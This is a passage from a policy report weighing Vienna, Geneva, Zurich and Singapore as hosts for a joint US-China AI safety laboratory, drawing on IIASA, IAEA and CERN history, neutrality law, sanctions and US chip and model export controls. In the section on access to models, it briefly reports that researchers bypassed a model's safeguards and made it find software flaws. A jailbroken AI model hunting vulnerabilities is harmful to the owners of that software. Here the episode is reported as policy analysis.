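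American membership survived because the government did not hold it. The National Academy left at the end of 1982, and a group that included Raiffa and Levien found a replacement in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private society in Massachusetts. The American Academy raised $1.15 million in 1983, 57 per cent of what it owed. The Soviet member paid $1.92 million that year and did not insist that the Americans pay the same.

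IIASA came close to losing both the United States and the Soviet Union. Many officials in Moscow saw no reason to pay while the American government did not. The Soviet leadership had already decided to withdraw when Gvishiani organized enough support to reverse the decision. The Royal Society, the British member, did leave, and nobody in Britain found the money to replace it.

The US government resumed its support slowly. From 1984 it allowed funding for individual projects, but each proposal took fourteen or fifteen months to review, partly because it needed security clearance. In 1989 the American Academy said it would give up its membership unless the government restored full support. Two computer security experts from Bell Laboratories inspected the institute that year. In December, as communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe, President George H. W. Bush decided that the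 United States would take part again.

Austria could do little about any of this. The Americans who were trying to save the membership briefed the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, but the American and Soviet governments made the decisions that mattered.

### American and Chinese membership today

The United States and China are now both members of IIASA. IIASA's *United States of America* lists the National Science Foundation as the current member organization and the source of the American contribution. The National Academy of Sciences was still the member organization at the end of 2025. The United States has remained a member under an administration that rejects global regulation of AI.

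The contributions are modest. *Support for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)*, Bureauify's copy of an American grant record, lists an NSF award of $4,190,400 for five years of contributions. If that figure is correct, the United States pays about $840,000 a year, less than half of what the Soviet member paid in 1983, even before adjusting for inflation.

China, by contrast, is raising its level of membership. It belongs through its National Natural Science Foundation, and IIASA's *Strengthening strategic cooperation with Chinese partners* reports that the foundation's president confirmed in Beijing that the higher level would apply from 2026. The annual report says that this doubles the Chinese contribution. The two countries also have some of the largest national groups on the staff. Russia and Ukraine both belong to IIASA, as do Iran and Israel.

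The institute's finances are weak, however. IIASA reports that income from members fell from €11.4 million in 2024 to €8.9 million in 2025, and that staff made temporary personal contributions to savings. It ranks disruption from outside political and financial decisions as its greatest risk.

Of the four candidate cities, only Vienna has a research institute nearby, IIASA, that the United States and China already fund together. A small programme there on the safety of open AI models would need no new treaty or headquarters, and would be a cheap way to find out whether the two governments wanted anything larger.

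### Why the atomic agency went to Vienna

The IAEA is an intergovernmental organization, so it could not have survived an American departure the way IIASA did. It grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The United States wanted an agency that would spread civilian nuclear technology under some kind of control and draw the Soviet Union into common rules. The Soviet Union was sceptical at first, but then joined the negotiations and wanted a proper share in running the resulting agency.

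Vienna became a possible site only in 1955, when the four powers that had occupied Austria since the Second World War left. The Austrian parliament declared permanent neutrality that October, as the Soviet leaders had expected when they agreed to leave. Geneva was an obvious alternative because it had the UN's European office and had hosted the UN's first major conference on atomic energy in the summer of 1955. The first General Conference of the new International Atomic Energy Agency nevertheless chose Vienna in October 1957.

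The two powers seem to have had nearly opposite reasons for agreeing. Vienna appealed to Moscow because it was close to the Soviet bloc and outside NATO, and because a prestigious agency there would suggest to other European countries that neutrality had benefits. Washington regarded Austria as Western in everything except its alliances, and thought an international agency would help keep it that way. A host can therefore suit two rivals who hope for different things from it, as long as neither hope depends on how the organization is run.

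An American also became the first director general, the Republican congressman Sterling Cole, although the Soviet side would have preferred someone from a neutral country. IIASA later similarly combined a site that Moscow preferred with an American director, and the ITER negotiators also traded the site for the top post. If China favoured Vienna for its UN connections, an American director might make the city easier for Washington to accept.

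The IAEA's neutral site in Vienna did not stop the American delegation from walking out of the agency's General Conference in September 1982, after the conference rejected Israel's credentials. The United States suspended its participation but returned early in 1983.

IIASA and the IAEA make a good comparison because they had the same host country and the same American administration stopped participating in both in the same year. It returned to the IAEA within months but stayed away from IIASA for seven years. The most likely explanation is that the United States needed nuclear inspections and could manage without joint research on energy and forests. In terms of the acceptance condition, the benefit *B* was far larger for the IAEA, while the site was practically the same.

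### CERN and the limits of Geneva's neutrality

CERN's founders chose Geneva in October 1952 over Copenhagen, Arnhem in the Netherlands and Longjumeau near Paris. Other governments saw Swiss neutrality as an advantage, but opponents in Geneva, led by the communist Party of Labour, argued that a nuclear physics laboratory would compromise that neutrality and make the city a target in a war. They forced a popular vote in the canton. Supporters replied that CERN would do no military work and would publish its results, and the founders put both commitments into its convention. In June 1953 voters supported the laboratory by 16,539 to 7,332, or about 69 per cent.

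An open research institute for AI could give Swiss voters the same assurances, but a testing laboratory could not promise to publish everything and would probably study models with military uses. Opponents in Geneva or Zurich could revive the argument of 1953, and they would have a stronger case than opponents did then.

Neutral ground did not bring the Soviet Union into CERN either. The twelve founding members were Western European states and Yugoslavia, and in 1956 the Soviet Union and its allies set up their own international laboratory at Dubna, north of Moscow. The two laboratories exchanged scientists. In 1967 CERN also agreed to work jointly with Soviet physicists at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, where they were completing what was then the world's most powerful accelerator. CERN supplied equipment for the machine, and its physicists took part in the experiments. This cooperation continued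 after the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. It was closer to the "parallel" work that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend for AI than to a joint laboratory, and half of it took place on Soviet territory.

CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and later decided not to renew the cooperation agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access to CERN, although those who found a post in another country could continue. The council kept a separate agreement with the international laboratory at Dubna, to Ukraine's displeasure. Switzerland had only one of more than twenty votes, so it could not have kept Russia in on its own.

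Russia is still a member of IIASA, where its representative sits on the same council as Ukraine's. Austria, which hosts IIASA, and Switzerland, which hosts CERN, are both neutral, so neutrality does not explain why Russia's position differs between the two. Russia was a founding member of IIASA, through the Soviet Academy of Sciences, but only an outside partner of CERN, whose members are mostly European governments that support Ukraine. China's place in the laboratory would be much safer as a founder with a veto than as a partner whose agreement comes up for renewal.

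### Where the comparison with AI fails

Vienna's neutrality made it easier for the United States and the Soviet Union to join IIASA and the IAEA, but it did not keep the United States in either body. Geneva's neutrality also did not keep Russia at CERN. A neutral site would probably have the same limited effect for an AI laboratory, which would also face difficulties that the older bodies did not.

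Commercial secrets are the most serious of these. McDonald writes that important people in both governments thought the United States could teach the Soviet Union something about systems analysis, and that everyone would gain if it did. Few American officials would now say this about frontier AI and China. IIASA could work openly because its methods were of no use to a competitor. Google DeepMind now works with IIASA on a map of the world's forests, which does not require the company to show anyone its unreleased models.

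A second problem is that private companies own those models. Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, could provide nearly everything IIASA needed, which was money, scholars and permission to travel. Their successors cannot hand over a company's models so easily. The essay for Chatham House contrasts this with the aerospace industry, where companies have to share information for safety reasons, and warns that commercial AI laboratories could come to dominate a public one that depends on them. The rescue of 1982 would not work for a testing laboratory either, because a private academy can pay a membership fee but cannot give foreigners access to companies' models if its government forbids it.

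AI also moves much faster than the subjects these bodies studied. IIASA's founders took six years to get from Johnson's approval to a signed charter, and spent about two of them disputing the site and the director's authority. An AI laboratory could avoid some delays. Chatham House notes that it can add chips and servers in stages, whereas CERN's largest accelerator took a decade to build. But adding equipment in stages would not speed up the diplomacy or the security reviews. If Washington took fourteen months to approve each joint project, as it did in the 1980s, a testing laboratory would get permission to examine a model long after the company had released it.

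## What neutrality means in Switzerland, Austria and Singapore

Switzerland and Austria are neutral by law, as they were when CERN and IIASA settled there. Singapore's non-alignment is only a policy, which a later government could change. But the law of neutrality deals almost entirely with war, so it gives foreign powers limited assurance when the United States and China are competing over chips, models and trade.

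### Switzerland

The European powers recognized Swiss neutrality in the Treaty of Paris of 1815. *Neutrality* (FDFA, 2026), a page from the Swiss foreign ministry, summarizes the duties of a neutral state, which come from the Hague Conventions of 1907. A neutral state must stay out of wars between other states, give neither side military support and keep its territory closed to both. If it restricts private exports of military equipment, it must treat both sides equally. In return, the warring states must respect its territory. These rules don't apply to civil wars or to operations that the UN Security Council has authorized.

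The ministry distinguishes this law from the policy of neutrality, which covers what a government chooses to do to make its neutrality credible. Sanctions are mostly a matter of policy. According to the ministry's fact sheet *Neutralität und Sanktionen* (EDA, 2026), the law neither requires nor forbids them. The exception is goods that affect a country's ability to fight, which Switzerland must restrict for both sides in a war or for neither. Switzerland therefore stayed out of the EU's oil embargo on Yugoslavia in the Kosovo conflict of 1998 and 1999, since Yugoslavia had no oil of its own and could not keep fighting without imports.

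Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia within days of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It also refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition on to Ukraine, because that would have favoured one side. The two decisions were legally consistent but annoyed both sides. According to Swissinfo's *What is the future of Swiss neutrality?*, Moscow declared that Switzerland was no longer neutral. Some historians date the change much earlier. Sacha Zala, quoted by the Swiss broadcaster SRF (2026), sees the real break in 1990, when Switzerland adopted UN sanctions against Iraq. René Roca, a historian who campaigned for stricter neutrality, agrees about the date but thinks the country should reverse course.

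The sanctions have grown steadily. In August, the Swiss government reported that about 2,790 people and organizations were under asset freezes (Federal Council, 2026). It also barred research and educational institutions from accepting Russian government grants, extending an existing ban. A similar ban aimed at China could force an open research institute in Zurich to refuse money from one of its two main members, unless its founding agreement provided an exemption.

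Opponents of the sanctions, led by the right-wing Swiss People's Party, tried to write strict neutrality into the constitution through a popular initiative. Its text is in the decree that put it to the vote, the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «Wahrung der schweizerischen Neutralität (Neutralitätsinitiative)»* (2026). A new Article 54a would have declared Swiss neutrality perpetual and armed. It would have banned Switzerland from joining military alliances, and from cooperating with them unless someone attacked Switzerland or prepared to attack it. It would also have banned Swiss sanctions on states at war, except for UN sanctions and measures to stop people from using Switzerland to evade others' sanctions.

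On 27 September 2026, 70.15 per cent of Swiss voters and every canton rejected an initiative to write stricter neutrality into the constitution. Ignazio Cassis, the foreign minister, said this was "not a vote against neutrality". That seems right. Fabio Wasserfallen, a political scientist at the University of Bern, said before the vote that the Swiss like neutrality and approve of how the government handles it (quoted in The Korea Times' *Swiss voters reject tighter neutrality rules that would have curbed NATO cooperation*, 2026). Russia had urged a yes vote, according to Business Standard's *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality in constitution*. China seems to have been calmer, as the report by its state news agency, Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026), mostly repeats what Cassis and the Swiss newspapers said.

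The initiative would have protected China from Swiss sanctions less than its supporters' slogans suggested. It would have banned sanctions only against states at war, so Switzerland could still have sanctioned China in peacetime over human rights or technology. But it would have stopped Switzerland from joining EU sanctions against China during a war over Taiwan, which present practice allows.

So far Switzerland has been careful with China. In March 2021 the EU imposed travel bans and asset freezes on four Chinese officials and one organization over the treatment of the Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss pursue ‘special path’ with China, says foreign minister*, Foreign Minister Cassis said Switzerland wanted to follow its own path because it could not build bridges if it always went along with other countries. The Chinese ambassador, Wang Shihting,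 later warned that relations would suffer if Switzerland adopted the EU measures, SABC News reported.

A month after one such warning, in December 2022, the Swiss government decided not to adopt the EU's sanctions on China and did not tell the public. Swissinfo's *Why is Switzerland refusing to follow EU sanctions on China?* reports that a newspaper revealed the decision the following year. There is no evidence that the warning caused the decision. But Ralph Weber, a professor at the University of Basel, believes the reasons were economic, and the newspaper reported that the government feared retaliation. Switzerland has had a free-trade agreement with China for over a decade, and the government's economic secretariat has published a summary of a modernized version (SECO, 2026).

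Switzerland has also shown this caution toward Russia. Aeby (2025), the head of sanctions at SECO, noted that Switzerland had not joined a separate EU sanctions regime of October 2024 against Russia's hybrid threats, meaning hostile acts short of war. Swiss neutrality therefore gives foreign powers a firm promise about war, but Switzerland decides everything else case by case. The 2022 decision may reassure Beijing, but it could equally suggest to Washington that Switzerland gives way when China complains.

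### Austria

Austria's constitutional law of 26 October 1955 declares permanent neutrality and commits Austria never to join a military alliance or allow foreign military bases on its territory. It contains nothing about trade or sanctions. Austria has the same duties in wartime as Switzerland, but it joined the European Union in 1995, and its peacetime position is now quite different from Switzerland's.

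The EU decides on sanctions unanimously, so Austria can block them. It can also abstain and let the others go ahead without it, as it did in 2022 when the EU began paying for weapons for Ukraine. But once Austria has agreed to a sanction, it must apply all of it. EU regulations apply directly in Austria, and the Austrian constitution expressly allows the country to take part in economic sanctions. The measures over Xinjiang that Switzerland declined to adopt are therefore binding in Austria.

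EU travel bans normally let a member state admit a listed person if it is legally required to as host of an intergovernmental organization, so a laboratory founded by treaty could probably bring a listed Chinese official to Vienna. A nongovernmental institute like IIASA could not count on this exception, so the legal form that saved IIASA's American membership would be a disadvantage here.

The EU also makes trade policy for all its members. Austria abstained in 2024 when the EU voted on extra tariffs for Chinese electric cars, but had to apply them. EU rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, determine which advanced equipment needs an export licence, though Austrian officials issue the licences. These rules would apply if the laboratory sent specialized hardware from Vienna to a partner in Shanghai. Switzerland often adopts similar controls, but it can depart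 from them.

Austrian politicians describe this position as military but not political neutrality. Karl Nehammer, then chancellor, said in 2022 that Austria was neutral and would remain so, while his government supported the sanctions on Russia. Beate Meinl-Reisinger, the current foreign minister, told the German newspaper *Die Welt* in 2025 that neutrality alone does not protect the country. Both Austria and Switzerland have joined the European Sky Shield Initiative, a project to build an integrated air and missile defence (Tétrault-Farber, *Neutral Switzerland joins European Sky Shield defence project*). Its members include many NATO states, but both governments say taking part does not commit them to defend anyone.

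### Where the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies in Vienna but not in Geneva, Zurich or Singapore. The Austrian Greens' complaint about the missing supervisory authority concerns this law. The difference between the cities is smaller than it sounds, because most of the law's duties fall on companies that sell or operate AI systems in the EU, wherever their offices are. A research group in Vienna often does not have to comply, even though a Singaporean company with customers in Germany does.

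The EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, such as trying an unfinished medical system on patients. An assessment body would fall outside the Act because it only reads and writes. A laboratory testing an unreleased model would mostly fall under the testing exclusion.

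An open research institute might come closer to the Act's limits if it published models it had modified. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties roughly when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Safety researchers rarely need nearly that much.

American companies might still dislike sending an unreleased model to an EU country, because the Commission can demand information about the most powerful models and evaluate them itself. But these powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, so testing in Singapore instead would not avoid them. The rules are still changing. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, while its transparency rules took effect in August 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer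 of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The Act is probably a small legal problem for a laboratory in Vienna and a somewhat larger political one, given how much the Trump administration dislikes European technology rules.

### Singapore

Singapore joined the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states that stayed out of the Cold War blocs, in 1970. But a 1990 agreement gives American forces access to its air and naval facilities, and in 2019 the two governments extended it to 2035. American aircraft carriers can dock at Changi Naval Base. Singapore says it is giving access to its own bases rather than hosting American ones, but Austria's 1955 neutrality law would hardly permit a similar arrangement.

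Singapore also has some defence ties with China. The two countries upgraded their defence agreement in 2019, hold joint exercises and agreed in 2023 to set up a hotline. These ties are much more limited than those with the United States, and Singapore has trained soldiers in Taiwan since the 1970s. However, China is Singapore's largest trading partner for goods, while the United States is its largest foreign investor.

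Singapore's government says it upholds principles instead of choosing sides. Lawrence Wong, the prime minister, told *The Economist* in 2024 that Singapore was neither pro-China nor pro-America but pro-Singapore. Singapore has still taken a stand in some disputes. It rarely imposes sanctions without a decision by the UN Security Council, but it did so against Russia in 2022, including export controls on electronics and computers. Its leaders argued that a small state cannot accept one country invading another.

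Singapore's position differed most clearly from legal neutrality in 2003, when Switzerland and Austria closed their airspace to American military flights for the invasion of Iraq, while Singapore let American ships and aircraft use its facilities. China has to assume that Singapore might do the same in a war over Taiwan. Singapore might refuse, because it follows a one-China policy and would have a great deal to lose, but no law would require it to.

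Businesses seem to find Singapore's position acceptable. Ang (2026) reports in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened applied AI laboratories there and that Tencent has increased its investment. So American and Chinese companies already work in the same city, although they do not have to show each other their models.

### Votes in the United Nations and answers to surveys

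What governments say about their own balance is weak evidence, so it helps to have some independent measures. The best-known uses votes in the UN General Assembly. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, give every country one position for each year on a scale that roughly measures support for the American-led international order. In simplified form, the model treats a country's vote on a resolution as depending on

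*β* × *θ* + *ε*

Here *θ* is the country's position that year, *β* measures how strongly the resolution divides countries along the scale, and *ε* stands for everything else that affected the vote. Each resolution also has two thresholds, one between yes and abstention and one between abstention and no. Fitting the model gives the positions and thresholds that best explain all the votes together.

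How often two countries vote the same way depends partly on the agenda. In a year with many resolutions about Israel, the United States would seem to have moved away from nearly everyone. Bailey and colleagues avoid this problem by using resolutions that recur in almost the same words each year. They hold the values for those resolutions constant, so a change in a country's votes shows up as a change in its position.

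The estimates place Switzerland and Austria close together, among the Western European states and between the United States and China. Singapore is near the middle of the world's countries and much closer to China than to the United States. On this measure, Singapore looks less Western than neutral Switzerland, even though it hosts American warships.

But the Assembly votes mostly on subjects such as the Middle East, nuclear disarmament and decolonization, and hardly ever on who may buy advanced chips. Austria, for example, has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the United States opposes, but that is a poor guide to how it would treat an American AI company. Singapore's position largely reflects votes it shares with other Asian and developing countries. The measure is more useful for showing that none of the three hosts simply votes with either power than for ranking the hosts.

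The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, asks people across Southeast Asia each year whether the region should side with China or the United States if it had to choose. A narrow majority chose China in 2024 (50.5 per cent) and the United States in 2025 (52.3 per cent). ISEAS gives each country equal weight, so a large sample from one country cannot dominate the result. Among Singaporean respondents, about six in ten chose the United States in 2024.

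The survey measures the views of well-informed professionals in government, universities, business, the media and civil society, which may differ from those of ordinary Singaporeans. When the Pew Research Center surveyed the general public in 2022, about two-thirds had a favourable view of China and only about half had a favourable view of the United States. A Singaporean government that wanted to side openly with Washington would have to take this public opinion into account.

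Nobody seems to have asked the Swiss and the Austrians the same survey question about neutrality. The nearest equivalent is a 2023 survey by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in Austria and ten other EU countries. On average, 62 per cent of respondents wanted their country to stay neutral in a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan. Most of those countries belong to NATO, so the wish to stay out of such a war is common in Europe even outside neutral countries. Austria also has a neutrality law, which makes it harder for a government to ignore that wish.

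### Membership of rival technology groupings

Membership of technology groupings is closer to the laboratory's subject. The most important US-led one is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI equipment. It aims to make its members less dependent on China in particular (dpa-AFX, *Norway Joins US-led Pax Silica Initiative*, 2026).

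Singapore was one of the seven founding signatories of *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025). The declaration does not name China, but it criticises overcapacity and unfair dumping, which are common American and European charges against Chinese industry. The signatories list "frontier foundation models" among the technologies they want to work on together, and undertake to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". Washington could cite that undertaking if Singapore proposed to give Chinese staff access to a closed American model.

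Singapore has played down the declaration. Its digital ministry called the declaration non-binding and emphasized investment and the public good (MDDI, 2025). Singapore sent a senior civil servant to sign it instead of a minister.

The European Commission announced on 25 June that it had signed the Pax Silica declaration on behalf of the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). This connects Austria to Pax Silica indirectly, but unlike Germany, the Netherlands and several other EU members, Austria has not signed for itself. Neither Austria nor Switzerland was among the 24 signatories after the June summit. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) counted 25 by August.

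None of the three hosts appears to have joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but this is uncertain because Gokce (2026) names only five of its 29 founding members: Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. Kazakhstan also joined Pax Silica in June, so a country can belong to both. If Singapore joined China's organization as well, Beijing would have less reason to complain about Singapore's membership of Pax Silica.

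The table adds three older groupings. The Artemis Accords are American-led principles for exploring space, and NASA's *List of the Signatories by Date* (2024) shows when each country signed them. The network of AI safety institutes, launched by the United States in 2024 and since renamed by its members, brings together government bodies that test AI models. China is not a member. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is a development bank that China founded and the United States has not joined.

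| Grouping | Led by | Switzerland | Austria | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | United States | Not by June 2026 | Only through the EU | Founding signatory |
| Artemis Accords | United States | Signed in 2024 | Signed in 2024 | Signed in 2022 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | United States at its launch | No | Only through the EU | Founding member |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | No sign of membership | No sign of membership | No sign of membership |
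| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | China | Founding member | Founding member | Founding member |

All three hosts lean towards the United States in technology, Singapore most and Switzerland least. This is nearly the reverse of their order in the UN votes, and the technology groupings are probably the better guide for a laboratory that studies AI models. Their membership in the bank shows that all three are willing to join a Chinese project when they see a benefit in it.

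### Legal neutrality in a contest over technology

The Hague Conventions would require Switzerland and Austria to treat the United States and China equally only if the two powers went to war with each other. Until then, either host could refuse visas to Chinese engineers, ban Chinese network equipment or adopt sanctions on a Chinese AI company without breaking the law of neutrality. The law also doesn't stop the two powers from restricting their own technology. Ang reports that in June 2026 the American government barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Mythos, and neutrality did not exempt the Swiss or Austrians.

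Formal status also made little difference for Manus, an AI company that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore and then sold itself to the American company Meta. In April 2026 Beijing ordered the parties to undo the sale because it considered the technology Chinese wherever the company was registered. Beijing would probably have done the same if Manus had moved to Zurich.

Defenders of legal neutrality can argue that it also affects what a state does in peacetime, because a permanently neutral state must avoid commitments that would prevent it from staying neutral later. This is why Switzerland and Austria belong to no alliance and host no foreign forces. China can therefore be fairly sure that no alliance will oblige their governments to help the United States against it, but it has no such assurance from Singapore. That assurance matters most for a testing laboratory, because the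 host's police and security services would protect the building.

Legal neutrality also affects domestic politics. The Korea Times reports that Lukas Reimann of the Swiss People's Party told reporters after the September vote that his party would hold the winners to their stated support for neutrality. He added that it might act again if the government adopted tougher sanctions. A Swiss government that turned sharply against China could therefore face another popular vote. Singapore's government would face no similar obstacle, though it would have to consider its trade with China.

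The law of neutrality would apply in full in a war over Taiwan, but it might not keep the laboratory open. Both governments would probably call their scientists home. The host would also have to decide whether the laboratory's work affected either side's ability to fight. A method for getting a model to find flaws in enemy computer networks might well affect it. Switzerland would then have to deny the method to both countries or to neither, and denying it to both would mean closing part of the laboratory.

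The conventions give little help with that decision, because the nearest thing in them to a data centre is a telegraph station. A neutral state need not stop belligerents from using its telegraph lines, but any restriction has to apply to both sides. These rules are already hard to apply to private computing. *Google's business dealings with Israel* (Gajardo and Fichter, 2026) reports that Google provides Israel with cloud services that were partly developed in Switzerland and that the Israeli military may also use. The law of neutrality binds states much more than companies, so it's unclear what, if anything, the Swiss government would have to do about this.

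The three countries' conduct in 2022 is a better guide to how they would act in a future conflict than their legal status. Switzerland and Austria were permanently neutral and Singapore was non-aligned, but all three sanctioned Russia. Beijing would be unwise to expect any of them to do nothing after an attack on Taiwan, even though none recognizes Taiwan as a state and sanctions on China would cost them far more than sanctions on Russia.

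The laboratory could get more useful promises in its agreement with the host. The host could promise to admit staff from every member, accept every member's contributions and exempt the laboratory's equipment from any sanctions the host adopted. Switzerland and Singapore could make all these promises on their own. Austria could promise visas for most staff, but it would need the agreement of the other EU countries, most of which are American allies, to grant exemptions from EU sanctions and export controls.

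## How Washington and Beijing can put pressure on a host

A host government can promise to admit staff from every member country, but Washington could still deny the laboratory American chips and models, and Beijing could stop Chinese scientists from travelling there. Either could also hurt the host's economy until its government gave way.

### Chips

American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the best AI chips, so the American government can restrict their sale almost anywhere. It does this through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The broadest attempt so far was the AI diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which BIS issued in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country but exempted most buyers in 18 allies and partners.

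BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists the 18 exempted countries, which do not include Switzerland, Austria or Singapore. BIS wanted exempted countries to have measures against diversion (the resale of chips to forbidden buyers) and wanted their companies to use AI in ways that advanced the security interests of the United States and its allies. Neutrality alone did not exclude a country, since the list included Ireland, which belongs to no military alliance.

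Under the rule, an organization in one of the three host countries could still have bought about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year with little more than a notice to BIS. Larger orders would have counted towards a national quota of about 50,000 chips for 2025 to 2027, unless the data centre met strict security conditions. An open research institute could have worked within these limits, but a testing laboratory would also have needed a licence to bring in the weights of the most advanced closed models. Putting its computers in Germany would not have helped, because the exemption did not cover organizations headquartered outside the listed countries.

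BIS never enforced any of this. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, it told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS formally rescinded the rule only when it issued that replacement, in November 2026.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, advanced chips now need a licence to go to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a company headquartered in the United States. An ordinary order from Geneva, Zurich or Vienna needs no licence, because Switzerland and Austria are not among these five countries or the roughly 40 that, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), already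 needed licences. In every country, however, suppliers need a licence for chips bound for a data centre that gives companies based in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s.

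The laboratory would not be a Chinese company, so its own research would probably fall outside this control. But the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The laboratory might need a licence if it used a large cluster to work on a Chinese developer's model. In Singapore it would need a licence for its own chips anyway, although it could probably rent time in an American company's data centre instead.

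The US Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the new rule, according to BIS (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent co-chairs the AI dialogue with China, and the rule took effect on the second day of the Shenzhen summit. American officials evidently saw no contradiction in discussing AI safety with China while limiting its access to chips, so good relations between the two countries would not necessarily protect a joint laboratory.

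### Why Singapore is on the list

BIS listed Singapore because of the risk of diversion. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly strong model, American officials began to investigate whether it had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Nvidia billed nearly a fifth of its sales to customers in Singapore, but said that shipments there accounted for less than 2 per cent of sales. Many companies pay through Singaporean offices, so the gap did not prove smuggling.

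Singapore's police raided 22 sites that February and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging they had misled suppliers about where servers would end up. The servers, worth about $390 million, had gone on to Malaysia. American officials later investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought around $2 billion of Nvidia's products. Nvidia said in 2025 it had found no sign of diversion, but The Vanguard USA writes that Washington has reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist.

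Singapore's government says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, though it prosecutes people who lie to suppliers. Singapore still ended up on the November list. A laboratory there would now need licences because of what a few traders may have done. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, had warned that the country might come to look like a grey zone for technology transfer, according to Milli Chronicle's *Singapore emerges as neutral AI hub amid intensifying US-China tech rivalry*.

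### Access to models

The United States can also cut off access to American models, and in June 2026 it did so overnight. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected partners in cyber defence. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred foreign nationals anywhere from using either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

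Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order even covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

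On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees could use it too, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

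If a testing laboratory in Geneva had been examining Mythos 5 when the letter arrived, all its staff, including the Americans, would have lost access that evening. Two weeks later, American organizations would have resumed work while the laboratory waited. Its Chinese scientists would probably have waited longest, because one legal ground for the order was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China would obtain the model. If the government had restored access for everyone except the Chinese scientists, the laboratory could have continued testing, but it would no longer have been a joint institution.

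The effect would have been the same in Zurich, Vienna or Singapore, because the order applied by nationality, not location. It would hardly have affected an assessment body. An open research institute would have lost a useful coding tool, but Anthropic's other models remained available.

The order's legal reasoning was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. But a victory in court might not protect a laboratory for long, because Congress is considering a bill that would let BIS control remote access to technology already under its export rules.

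Close allies fared no better than neutral countries would have. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June and that the EU lost it within days. European officials then had to negotiate with the White House rather than Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Britain was told it had "zero chance" of an exemption, though other reports say the British government denied asking for one.

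The order also shows how few people need to agree before the United States cuts off a laboratory. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. The diplomats who negotiated the laboratory's founding agreement might learn of a suspension at the same time as its staff.

### Tariffs and sanctions

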